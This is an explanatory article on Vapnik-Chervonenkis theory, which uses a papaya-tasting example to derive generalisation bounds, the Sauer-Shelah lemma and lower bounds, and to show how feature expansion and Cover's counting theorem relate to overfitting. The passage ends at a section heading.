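# VC dimension, feature expansion and overfitting: what the bounds predict and why they often fail

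## What do overfitting, VC dimension and a generalisation bound mean?

Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) theory is the part of statistics and machine learning that relates the flexibility of a prediction method to its errors on new data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed it in the Soviet Union from the late 1960s. Its central quantity, the VC dimension, measures how many data points a family of prediction rules can fit however the points are labelled. Its best-known results are bounds, which guarantee that a rule's error on new data will exceed its error on the training data by no more than a certain amount. That amount grows with the VC dimension and shrinks with more data.

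When a model is too simple for the data, a common remedy is feature expansion, which gives the same model extra quantities computed from each input, such as squares and products, so that it can fit many more patterns. In VC theory, this extra flexibility means that more training examples are needed to guarantee that the model generalises. For large neural networks, the requirement looks absurd. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, puts it at "perhaps trillions or more" examples, although networks often do well with thousands.

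### Errors on old data and new

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) begins with the example of a newcomer to an island who wants to use a papaya's softness and colour to predict whether it will be tasty. The newcomer tastes n papayas and records each one's softness and colour as two numbers (so the number of raw inputs, m, is 2), along with a label, 1 for tasty and 0 for not. A prediction rule assigns a label to every combination of softness and colour.

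The rule's training error is the fraction of the n tasted papayas that it gets wrong. Its test error is the probability that it gets a new papaya from the same island wrong. The newcomer can calculate the training error exactly but can only estimate the test error, because nobody has tasted every papaya on the island. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, rearrange this as test error equals training error plus gap. The equation is true by definition, but it is useful because it shows that once training has made the training error small, only a large gap can make the test error large.

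A small training error is easy to get. Suppose the island's papayas are spread evenly over a square of area 2 in the softness-colour plane, and the tasty ones fill a smaller square of area 1 inside it. A rule could look up each papaya in the newcomer's notes, repeat the recorded label if it finds an exact match, and otherwise answer "not tasty". Its training error would be zero, but its test error would be one half, no better than a coin toss, because a new papaya almost never matches an old one exactly and half of all papayas are tasty.

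Overfitting usually means a large gap between training error and test error. Course slides from the University of Edinburgh also give a stricter definition, in which a model overfits if some other model has a higher training error and a lower test error. A model with 10% training error and 12% test error has a small gap, but it overfits in the strict sense if another model scores 11% on both. A model with no training error and 10% test error has a larger gap, but it doesn't overfit in the strict sense if no available model has a lower test error. A bound on the gap concerns only the usual sense.

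The newcomer can rule out the memorising rule by deciding, before tasting anything, to consider only rules of the form "tasty inside this upright rectangle, not tasty outside it". The set of all rules that a model can represent is its hypothesis class. If the class is narrow, even its best rule may make mistakes, as the best rectangle does when the tasty papayas do not fill a rectangle. A broader class reduces these mistakes but contains more rules that fit the sample by luck. Textbooks traditionally draw test error as a U-shaped curve that falls and then rises as the class grows. Hardt and Recht reproduce this curve and remark that it does not much resemble what practitioners observe.

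### Adding features

Now suppose the tasty papayas fill a disc of radius r. If x₁ and x₂ are softness and colour measured from the disc's centre, a papaya is tasty when x₁² + x₂² is less than r². The hypothesis class is all straight lines, with "tasty" on one side and "not tasty" on the other. No line classifies every papaya correctly, because any line with the whole disc on one side also has some of the surrounding untasty papayas on that side.

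If we compute a third number for each papaya, z = x₁² + x₂², and plot the papayas in three dimensions, the flat square bends into a bowl. The tasty papayas lie at the bottom, below height r², and the horizontal plane z = r² separates them from the rest. The model is still linear, in that it compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, but z is now one of those inputs. The fixed function that turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₂, z) is called a feature map. It turns m = 2 inputs into N = 3 features, and because N is larger than m, it is a feature expansion.

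The plane can also be tilted or vertical. A tilted plane cuts the bowl along a curve that looks from above like a circle with a different centre, and a vertical plane gives an ordinary line. The new class therefore contains the insides and outsides of all circles, plus everything in the old class. Four tasted papayas, three at the corners of a triangle and one inside it, can be labelled in 2⁴ = 16 ways. Lines can produce 14 of these, but not the two in which the inner papaya has one label and all three corners have the other. Planes over the three features can produce all 16. Some of the labellings that a richer class can produce may reflect real patterns in papayas. But if the newcomer had labelled the four by tossing coins, the expanded model would have fitted those labels perfectly too, even though they contained no information about papayas.

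With enough features, a linear model can represent even the memorising rule. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set this as an exercise. One solution is to multiply together the squared distances from x to each tasty papaya in the notes and put a minus sign in front. The result is zero at the recorded tasty papayas and negative everywhere else, so "tasty if the result is at least zero" is exactly the memorising rule. Each squared distance has degree two, so ten tasty papayas give a polynomial of degree 20, and there are 230 powers and products of two inputs up to that degree, not counting the constant. A linear model over those 230 features can therefore represent a rule with no training error and a test error of one half, though training would not necessarily select that rule from among the many that fit.

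### Shattering and VC dimension

Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured this flexibility by counting labellings. A hypothesis class shatters a set of points if, for every possible labelling of those points, the class contains a rule that produces it. The VC dimension of the class, written d here, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. If the class can shatter sets of any size, d is infinite.

Thresholds on a line are a simple example. Each rule gives the label 1 to every number below some cut-off and 0 to every other number. A single point can get either label if the cut-off is moved. With two points, no threshold can label the left one 0 and the right one 1, because any cut-off that gives the left point 0 also gives the right point 0, so the VC dimension d is 1.

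Each interval rule assigns 1 to the numbers inside an interval and 0 to the rest. Given two points, an interval can cover both, either one alone, or neither, so all four labellings are possible. Given three points, no interval can cover the outer two and miss the middle one, so the VC dimension d is 2.

For lines in the plane, d = 3. A line can leave all three corners of a triangle on the same side or cut off any one of them, and either side may carry the label 1, so all eight labellings are possible. No set of four points allows every labelling. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, because the two diagonals would then lie on different sides of the line and could not cross. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the labelling that fails is the one from the papaya example, where the inner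 point has a different label from the corners. If three of the points are in a row, no line can separate the middle one from its two neighbours.

As Burges (1998) points out in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, a class with VC dimension d must shatter at least one set of d points, but not necessarily every such set. Lines in the plane, for example, have d of at least 3 because they can shatter the corners of a triangle, even though they cannot shatter three points in a row. Showing that d is less than 4 requires ruling out every set of four points.

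In these examples, d is roughly the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not true in general. Burges describes a class with a single parameter α, whose rules label a number x by the sign of sin(αx). With a large enough α, the wave oscillates fast enough to match any labels on a suitably chosen set of points, however large the set, so d is infinite. But the class cannot shatter even four equally spaced points.

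The ability to shatter a large set is bad for learning because the labels of some examples in the set don't narrow down the labels of the rest. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." Suppose that a class shatters a large set of papayas and the newcomer tastes half of them. Whatever the results, every possible labelling of the untasted half belongs to some rule in the class that fits the tasted half perfectly.

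### What a generalisation bound asserts

A generalisation bound is a theorem of roughly this form: with high probability over the draw of the training sample, test error is at most training error plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the capacity of the hypothesis class and shrinks as the sample size n grows. The VC bound measures capacity by the VC dimension d, and its penalty scales roughly as √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms.

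The bound holds only "with high probability" because a sample may be unrepresentative. On an island where 70% of papayas are tasty, a newcomer might happen to taste only bad ones, and no method can learn much from that. The bound allows for a small probability, usually written δ, that the sample is unrepresentative enough to make the inequality fail. It also assumes that the training papayas and the new ones come independently from the same population, but it assumes nothing about what that population looks like, which Burges calls remarkable.

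Estimating the error of a rule fixed in advance doesn't require VC theory, because the average error on fresh examples is enough. Dive into Deep Learning calculates that about 15,000 examples give the true error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Training, however, picks a rule because it fits the sample. Among many rules, some will look better on the sample than they really are, and training tends to find them. VC theory addresses this with uniform convergence, which means that training and test error are close for every rule in the class at the same time, including whichever one training picks.

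Another way to get a bound is to test the chosen rule on data held out from training. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, grants that this bound is about as tight as one could want, but objects that it explains nothing. Good results on held-out data indicate that the rule will do well on unseen data, but they don't show why training found such a rule.

### True, informative, or good at ranking

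People often confuse three questions about these bounds: whether a bound is true, whether its value is informative, and whether it ranks models correctly.

The least demanding requirement for a bound is that it be true. *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022) gives the example of an upper bound of 2 on the error rate, which is "useless but valid". Burges tried to violate the VC bound with a "notebook classifier", which records a limited number of labels and gives one fixed answer for everything else. Its test error is one half on evenly balanced random data, but the bound held for every notebook size up to the sample size.

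*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) calls a true bound vacuous when its value is no better than the error rate of random guessing, which on the papaya island means any bound of one half or more. Other works use the term more narrowly. In *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), a bound is vacuous only when it exceeds the largest value the loss can take, which for an error rate is 100%. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a network will misread fewer than 500% of new handwritten digits. The VC bound can be vacuous even when the model is not enormous. Burges calculated that with 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the penalty alone passes 1 once d exceeds about 0.37n, or 3,700. This does not refute the theorem, because a uniform convergence bound may be valid and still numerically loose for models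 that fit their training data exactly, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

How much a bound's looseness matters depends on its purpose. Nagarajan argues that a high-stakes application needs a tight bound, whereas someone choosing between two models may need only their ranking. For explanation, Nagarajan would accept an extremely large bound if it tracked the real generalisation gap, for instance by growing as the labels get noisier. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) likewise lists non-vacuousness as only one of seven criteria for a theory.

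A bound can be far above the true error and still help to choose between models, as an experiment by Burges shows. Burges trained support vector machines, which are linear classifiers over a very large set of implicit features, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 60,000 more, varying one setting that controls how finely the features distinguish between images. The figure Burges computed from the VC bound was about a hundred times the measured test error, and it was not a strict guarantee, because the estimate of the VC dimension came from a closely related classifier. Yet it was lowest at the same setting as the test error. When Burges repeated the experiment with the digits 2 to 9, the setting with the lowest figure was within a factor of two of the best one (the digit 1 was inconclusive). Another bound, based on how many training examples determine the decision boundary,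 was much closer to the true error but did not help to choose the setting, because it had no minimum in the range Burges tried.

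## How is the VC bound derived, and what does it guarantee?

The derivation starts with a guarantee for a single rule fixed before seeing any data, then extends it to a finite list of rules and finally to an infinite class. The last step is the hard one, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved it in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). They had a draft in 1966 and announced the result in 1968, but the proofs did not appear until 1971. Later textbooks use random coin tosses to derive a bound of the same form with smaller constants.

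### From one rule to many

Suppose the newcomer to the island commits to one rule before tasting any papaya. Each papaya is then like a toss of a biased coin, which comes up "wrong" with probability equal to the rule's test error. The training error is the fraction of wrong tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value. The probability that the training error is lower than the test error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

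gap ≤ √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With n = 1,000 papayas and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.039. Lowering this bound on the gap to 0.01 requires about 15,000 papayas, the sample size given in Dive into Deep Learning.

The inequality no longer applies once the newcomer uses the sample to choose the rule, because the chosen rule may look better on the sample than it really is. If there are only M rules, the union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So if we allow each rule a failure probability of δ/M, then with probability at least 1 − δ none of them fails, and every rule satisfies

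gap ≤ √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)).

Because M appears inside a logarithm, the penalty grows slowly as rules are added. With 1,000 papayas, going from one rule to a million raises the penalty from 0.039 to 0.092.

But there are infinitely many upright rectangles, so ln M is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound. The union bound is loose here because it adds up failure probabilities as if no two rules ever failed on the same sample, when in fact nearly identical rectangles fail on almost exactly the same samples.

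These rectangles also produce only finitely many different labellings of n papayas. As Seldin explains in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), rules that label the sample identically have the same training error, so we can't use the sample to prefer one to another, and choosing between them introduces no bias. But we can't simply replace M with the number of labellings, because two rules can agree on the whole sample and still have different test errors, which depend on every papaya on the island.

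### A second sample and random signs

We can get around this by imagining a second sample of n papayas from the same island, called a ghost sample. On average, a rule's error on the ghost sample equals its test error, so we can compare the rule's errors on two finite samples instead of comparing its error on one sample with its error on the whole island.

The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* carries this out as follows. Let G be the largest gap of any rule in the class, given the newcomer's sample. Replacing one papaya changes every rule's training error by at most 1/n, so it changes G by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to quantities that no single example can change much, then gives

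G ≤ (average of G over all samples) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The second term is the same as for a single rule. What remains is to bound the average of G.

That average is no larger than the average of the biggest difference, over all rules, between ghost error and training error. We pair each papaya in the sample with one in the ghost sample and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. All 2n papayas come independently from the same population, so swapping doesn't change the second average. We can then hold the papayas fixed and treat the coin tosses as the only source of chance.

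Some algebra then shows that the average of G is at most the Rademacher complexity of the class. To define this quantity, we write the two labels as +1 and −1 and let σ₁, …, σₙ be the results of n fair coin tosses, also written as +1 or −1. For each rule h, the average of σᵢh(xᵢ) over the sample measures how well the rule's labels match the coin tosses. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the largest such average in the class.

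If the best rule matches a fraction q of the tosses, its score is 2q − 1. A class that can always match 60% of them has a complexity of 0.2. A single fixed rule has a complexity of 0, because it matches half the tosses on average. A class that shatters the sample matches them all and has a complexity of 1. The first term of the bound therefore measures how well the class can fit labels that contain no information.

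For any one labelling, the probability of a score of t or more is at most e^(−nt²/2). If the class produces K labellings of the sample, the union bound limits the probability that any of them scores t or more to K e^(−nt²/2). This equals 1 at t = √(2 ln K/n), so we should expect the best score to rarely be much above that value. Massart's lemma makes this precise: the expected best score is at most √(2 ln K/n). The union bound is now applied to the K labellings of n papayas instead of the M rules.

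### Why the number of labellings stops doubling

The growth function of a class, Π(n), is the largest number of labellings the class can produce on any n points. For thresholds on a line it is n + 1, because the cut-off can fall in any of n + 1 places relative to the points. If a class shatters some set of n points, then Π(n) = 2ⁿ. Putting K = 2ⁿ into Massart's lemma gives a bound of √(2 ln 2), or about 1.2. As Sutherland (2025) points out in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, this is useless because no gap can exceed 1. The bound becomes informative only if Π(n) grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

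Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that there is nothing in between. Either Π(n) equals 2ⁿ for every n, or a fixed power of n limits its growth. Their exponent was one larger than necessary. The sharp version is the Sauer-Shelah lemma, after Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah, who published it independently in 1972. For a class of VC dimension d, it gives

Π(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d for n ≥ d,

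where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n and e is about 2.718. For d = 3, the difference from 2ⁿ soon becomes enormous:

| Points n | All possible labellings, 2ⁿ | Most that a class with d = 3 can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,351 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 166,751 |

We can see why by adding the points one at a time. Each labelling of the earlier points that the class can produce extends to the new point with either one label or both. If both are possible, we say the labelling branches. Each new point therefore raises the number of labellings by the number that branch. As long as the class shatters all the points, including the new one, every labelling branches and the total doubles.

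This cannot continue beyond d points. If the branching labellings shattered some d of the earlier points, the class would shatter those points together with the new one, because each branching labelling allows both labels on the new point. The class would then shatter d + 1 points, which contradicts the definition of d. The branching labellings can therefore shatter at most d − 1 points, so the lemma bounds their number with d − 1 in place of d.

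For thresholds, where d = 1, the branching labellings can't shatter a single point, so there is only one, and each new point adds one labelling. For intervals, where d = 2, the nth point adds at most n labellings, so the total grows like n². Each further unit of VC dimension raises the power of n by one. Summing these increments gives the sum in the lemma.

Sutherland proves the lemma another way, using Alain Pajor's result that the number of labellings a class produces on a set is at most the number of the set's subsets that the class shatters, including the empty subset. No shattered subset has more than d points, so the number of labellings is at most the number of subsets with d or fewer points, which is the sum in the lemma. In the example of three papayas at the corners of a triangle and one inside, lines shatter all 15 subsets other than the full set of four, and they produce 14 labellings.

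### The bound and its size

By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, ln Π(n) is at most d ln(en/d). Substituting this for ln K completes the derivation. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

gap ≤ √(2d ln(en/d)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This guarantee is a form of uniform convergence because it holds for all the rules at once on a single sample. The first term accounts for choosing a rule from the class, and the second allows for an unrepresentative sample.

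Lines in the plane have VC dimension d = 3, so with 95% confidence, the bound on the gap is 0.24 for 1,000 papayas and 0.086 for 10,000. If we ignore the logarithm, the first term scales as √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as much data.

The constants depend on the proof. Vapnik and Chervonenkis did not use coin tosses for each pair. They considered all the ways of rearranging 2n examples into two halves, and found that the probability of any gap, in either direction, exceeding ε is at most 4Π(2n)e^(−nε²/8). Combined with the Sauer-Shelah lemma, this gives what Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, calls the standard VC bound:

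gap ≤ √((8d ln(2en/d) + 8 ln(4/δ))/n).

For lines, this comes to 0.46 with 1,000 papayas and 0.16 with 10,000, about twice the other version's values. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) also uses the ghost sample, but makes fewer approximations when calculating how errors divide between the two samples. Its bound is significantly tighter than Vapnik's for various practical values of n and d.

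Even the logarithm of n/d can be avoided. It arises because the proof counts two labellings separately even if they differ on only one papaya. A technique called chaining compares rules coarsely at first and then in increasing detail, so that near-duplicates add little to the bound. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that chaining reduces the number of examples needed for a gap of at most ε to a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². No bound that holds for all distributions can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

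### A faster rate when training error is zero

If the chosen rule makes no mistakes on the sample, the bound on its test error improves from about √(d/n) to about d/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

A rule's training error varies less from sample to sample when its errors are rare. If its test error is p, its training error has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 papayas, this is 0.016 when p is 50% but only 0.003 when p is 1%. Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the noisiest case, p = 50%, so its bound is loose for accurate rules.

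For a rule with a test error of 5% and a sample of 200 papayas, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.37 on the probability of zero training error. The actual probability is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. In general, a rule with test error ε classifies all n papayas correctly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The exponent contains ε where Hoeffding's contains 2ε², so for small ε this bound shrinks much faster as n grows.

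The ghost sample extends this to infinite classes. Suppose a rule has test error of at least ε but makes no mistakes on the real sample. It will probably make at least εn/2 mistakes on the ghost sample. If we now shuffle the 2n papayas and divide them at random, each mistake has at most an even chance of landing in the ghost half given that the previous ones did. All of them land there with probability at most 2^(−εn/2). The union bound over labellings then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule with zero training error satisfies

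test error ≤ (2/n)(d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

For lines that separate the papayas perfectly, this gives an error bound of 0.076 with 1,000 papayas and just under 0.01 with 10,000, compared with 0.24 and 0.086 from the general bound. Ten times as much data cuts the error bound by a factor of about eight, while the general bound falls by a factor of less than three.

The same rate appears in geometry. Alon and colleagues describe a theorem of Haussler and Welzl about families of sets with VC dimension d. If a random sample from a finite population has on the order of (d/ε) ln(1/ε) points, then with constant probability it includes a point from every set in the family that contains at least a fraction ε of the population. If each set consists of the points where one rule errs, then with the same probability every rule with test error of at least ε makes at least one mistake on the sample.

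The rate changes gradually between the two cases. Seldin presents refinements of Hoeffding's inequality in which the main term is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. For VC classes, results of this kind give a gap of roughly √(pd/n) + d/n, ignoring logarithms, where p is the training error. This reduces to d/n when p is zero, and the first term dominates when p is large.

### Finite VC dimension and learnability

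A class of rules is learnable if, for any chosen ε and δ, some training algorithm given enough examples finds a rule whose test error is within ε of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples may depend on ε and δ, but the same number must be enough for every distribution of the data. By the fundamental theorem of learnability, a class of rules with two possible labels is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

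Finite VC dimension is enough for learning because of uniform convergence. Suppose the sample is large enough that every rule's training error is within ε/2 of its test error, and a learner picks the rule with the lowest training error. That rule's test error is at most ε/2 above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the best rule in the class, which is at most ε/2 above the best rule's test error. The chosen rule's test error is therefore within ε of the best rule's.

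Seldin's example of student birthdays shows why finite VC dimension is also necessary. The task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day of the month. There are 2n students, and the hypothesis class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to them. A random sample of n students covers at most half of them, and the learner can only guess the rest. The expected test error is therefore at least one quarter, even though the class contains a perfect rule.

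More data would solve the problem if the number of students were fixed. But a class with infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, so for any n there is a set of 2n points on which the same problem occurs, and no sample size is enough for every distribution.

### The distributions behind the lower bounds

For finite d, similar constructions show that neither rate can be improved much in the worst case. Mohri gives two such theorems, which apply to every training algorithm.

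The first theorem applies when some rule in the class is perfect. For any algorithm, there is a distribution on which its test error exceeds (d − 1)/(32n) with probability at least 1/100. This distribution is over d points that the class shatters. One point has nearly all the probability, and each of the other d − 1 has probability 1/(4n).

Suppose d = 101 and n = 10,000. The sample will contain about 25 draws from the 100 rare points, so it will usually miss at least 75 or so of them. Because the class shatters the points, the labels of the others don't help predict the labels of the missing ones. If the true labels were set by fair coin flips, any algorithm would get about half the missing points wrong. This is an average over all possible labellings, so at least one labelling must be bad for the algorithm, though the average doesn't show which one.

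The second theorem covers the case where even the best rule makes mistakes. For any algorithm, there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, its test error exceeds that of the best rule by more than √(d/(320n)). In this distribution, the d shattered points are equally likely. Each time a point appears, its label is drawn at random, with one label slightly more likely than the other. The best rule gives each point its more likely label, and the learner has to work out which label that is.

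With d = 100 and n = 10,000, each point appears about 100 times. Suppose every coin favours one side by 55% to 45%. A learner who follows the majority at each point will pick the wrong side at about 16 of the 100 points, because the less likely side sometimes comes out ahead in 100 tosses. Each wrong choice raises the test error by 10 percentage points on 1% of the data, for a total excess of about 1.6 percentage points. A stronger bias would make the favoured side easier to identify, while a weaker one would make each wrong choice add less error. The bias that produces the largest excess error is of order √(d/n), and so is the excess error.

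The upper and lower bounds scale the same way, but their values differ. If the coins for those 100 points were perfectly fair, the rule that best fits the sample would have a training error of about 46% and a test error of 50%, a gap of about 4 percentage points. The VC bound for the same d and n is 35 points, more than eight times the gap, even though the labels are pure noise on a shattered set.

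### Why a large bound does not predict a large gap

On most distributions, the difference could be much greater. The growth function is a maximum over all possible positions of the points, and Sutherland remarks that the bound loses all dependence on the distribution at that step. The bound therefore holds for every distribution, but it has to be large enough for the worst one, which *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes as the one a "malicious Adversary" would choose.

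Suppose an island has only ten kinds of papaya, and all papayas of the same kind have the same softness and colour. No class, not even one of infinite VC dimension, can label ten kinds in more than 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. With 1,000 papayas and 95% confidence, the union bound for finitely many rules then limits the gap between training error and true error to 0.07, whereas the VC bound for a class of infinite dimension gives no limit.

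Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 paper also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for uniform convergence under a particular distribution. The condition uses the number of labellings on a random sample of n points instead of the maximum number, and requires the average logarithm of that number, divided by n, to tend to zero as n grows. It holds for every class on the island with ten kinds of papaya, but the newcomer can't check it because the newcomer doesn't know the distribution.

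The bound does not depend on the training algorithm either. It limits the largest gap of any rule in the class, whether or not training would ever choose that rule. A newcomer might ignore the papayas and always give the same answer. We could treat that rule as a choice from any class that contains it, including one with an enormous VC bound, but Hoeffding's inequality would still limit the gap to 0.039 with 1,000 papayas. Real algorithms do use the data, but they may consistently favour some of the rules that fit it over others, and the bound does not take this into account.

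A small VC bound therefore guarantees a small gap, but the gap can also be small when the bound is large. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for every algorithm and every sample size there is some distribution on which learning fails. Predicting that a particular model will overfit also requires showing that its data resemble such a distribution and that its training algorithm selects a rule with a large gap.

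## How does adding features change the VC dimension?

Adding a fixed feature to a linear classifier raises its VC dimension by at most one. The total can still become very large, because some common feature maps turn a few inputs into hundreds of features, and others produce infinitely many. Neural networks adjust their features during training, which raises the VC dimension further.

### Linear classifiers

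A linear classifier with an intercept computes a weighted sum of its N features, adds a constant (the intercept), and assigns a label according to the sign of the total. Its VC dimension is N + 1. For example, lines in the plane (N = 2) have VC dimension d = 3.

To show that d is at least N + 1, Sutherland uses the origin together with the N points that have one feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. We give each point an arbitrary label, +1 or −1. We then set each feature's weight to the label of the point where that feature is 1, and the intercept to half the origin's label. At the origin, the total is just the intercept, which has the right sign. At every other point, the total is that point's label plus or minus one half, which has the same sign as the label.

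Radon's theorem shows that d is less than N + 2. It states that any N + 2 points in N dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, where a group's convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains it. If a linear classifier labeled one group +1 and the other −1, each hull would lie entirely on its own side of the boundary, so a point in both hulls would have to be on both sides, which is impossible. In the plane, the theorem covers the earlier cases of four papayas: crossing diagonals, a point inside a triangle, and three points in a row.

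We can prove Radon's theorem by counting equations. We look for N + 2 numbers, one per point and not all zero, that add up to zero and also give zero when we multiply each point by its number and add the results. These conditions give N + 1 linear equations in N + 2 unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists. Some of the numbers are positive and some negative, because they add up to zero. If we move the negative terms to the other side and divide by the sum of the positive numbers, we get a weighted average of the points in one group that equals a weighted average of the points in the other. That shared average lies in both groups' convex hulls.

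### Features that add nothing

The same reasoning works for any fixed functions of the input. Suppose a classifier labels each input by the sign of a weighted sum of k functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Richard Dudley proved that the class of all such classifiers, with the functions fixed and the weights free to vary, has VC dimension exactly k. The intercept is the weight on the constant function 1, so N features give a VC dimension of N + 1.

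For the papayas in the disc, the functions were x₁, x₂, x₁² + x₂² and the constant, so d = 4, and classifiers built from these functions cannot produce all 32 labellings of any set of five papayas.

A redundant feature leaves d unchanged. If the newcomer recorded softness in a second unit, or added the average of softness and colour, the model would have another weight but no new rules. Whether a feature is redundant can also depend on the possible inputs. If every input is either 0 or 1, then x² equals x, so squared features add nothing. A quadratic in ten such inputs has 66 coefficients but a VC dimension of 56.

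### Polynomial features with ten inputs

A common feature expansion uses all powers and products of the m inputs up to some degree p. It has C(m + p, p) terms, including the constant. Each term corresponds to a way of dividing p units of degree among the m inputs and a dummy input that takes any unused units. We can represent each division as a row of p units and m dividers, and there are C(m + p, p) ways to choose the positions of the units. With two inputs and degree 20, this gives 231 terms, which are the 230 features mentioned earlier plus the constant.

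If the inputs can take any real values, no term is a weighted sum of the others, so the VC dimension equals the number of terms. Suppose the newcomer now takes ten measurements of each papaya and tastes 10,000 papayas. With 95% confidence, the bound derived earlier,

gap ≤ √(2d ln(en/d)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

gives these values:

| Degree | VC dimension d | Examples per coefficient | Bound on the gap |
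|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 909 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 66 | 152 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 286 | 35 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1,001 | 10 | 0.83 |

At degree 3 the bound exceeds one half, so it is vacuous even for a rule with no training error, although the newcomer still has 35 examples for every coefficient. The first term of the bound falls below one half only when n is more than about 37 times d. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 22,500 papayas at degree 1 and about 500,000 at degree 3.

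The sharper bound for rules with zero training error becomes uninformative at a slightly higher degree. It limits the test error to 0.43 at degree 3 but exceeds 1 at degree 4.

The actual gap can again be much smaller than the bound. Suppose the newcomer labels the 10,000 papayas by tossing coins and fits the 286 coefficients by least squares, which minimises the total squared difference between the model's outputs and the labels. The fitted rule would match about 57% of the training labels and 50% of new ones. The gap would be about 7 percentage points, while the bound is 52.

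### How many features does it take to fit random labels?

We can calculate how many features a linear classifier needs to perfectly fit labels assigned by coin toss. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings of n points that a linear classifier can produce. The result is usually called Cover's theorem, after his 1965 journal article, although he credited several earlier authors and traced their proofs to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli.

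The formula is simplest if we count the constant as one of the N features, so that there are N weights in total and no separate intercept. The points must be in general position, which means that any N of their feature vectors (or all of them, if there are fewer than N) are linearly independent. Then

number of separable labellings = 2[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, N−1)].

For four papayas and lines in the plane, n = 4 and N = 3, so the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14, the number we found earlier.

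*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) proves the formula by adding points one at a time, much as in the proof of the Sauer-Shelah lemma. If a boundary that separates the earlier points according to their labels can pass through the new point, the new point can take either label, because a tiny shift of the boundary puts it on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one free weight, so the number of labellings of the earlier points that allow both labels is the count for those points with N − 1 features. The proof of the Sauer-Shelah lemma only bounds this number, whereas this proof gives it exactly.

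Dividing the formula by 2ⁿ gives the probability that a labelling chosen uniformly at random is separable. This equals the probability of getting at most N − 1 heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses. When n is no larger than N, the probability is 1, so the classifier can fit every labelling. When n = 2N, the probability is exactly one half, because getting at most N − 1 heads in 2N − 1 tosses means getting fewer heads than tails.

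With many features, a random labelling changes abruptly from almost certainly separable to almost certainly not as points are added. For N = 1,001, a random labelling of 2,002 points is separable half the time. With 10% fewer points, the chance of failure is about one in a million, and with 10% more, the chance of success is about one in 100,000. Cover therefore proposed 2N, or two examples per weight, as the natural capacity of a linear classifier, which agreed with earlier experiments by other researchers.

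A model needs 5,000 features to have an even chance of perfectly fitting 10,000 papayas with coin-toss labels. With ten inputs, a polynomial of degree 5 has 3,003 features and would almost certainly fail. One of degree 6 has 8,008 and would almost certainly succeed, and one of degree 7 has 19,448, enough to fit every possible labelling. The VC bound stops giving any guarantee at degree 3, well before the model can fit random labels perfectly.

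Cover also considered when the training data determine the label of a new point. A new point is ambiguous if some of the rules that fit the training data perfectly label it +1 and others label it −1. If all separable labellings are equally likely, the probability that a new point is ambiguous is the number of separable labellings with N − 1 features divided by the number with N. With the 286 cubic features, about 93% of new papayas would be ambiguous after 572 examples, but only about 3% after 10,000.

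If the true rule is a cubic, a cubic that fits the sample perfectly can misclassify only ambiguous papayas, so its average test error would be at most 3%, compared with a VC limit of 43%. Cover's figure is an average over labellings, and the error could be much higher for some of them. The figure also leaves out two things Cover expected to matter in practice: examples of the same class tend to cluster, and training often puts the boundary midway between the classes.

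### When the data are not in general position

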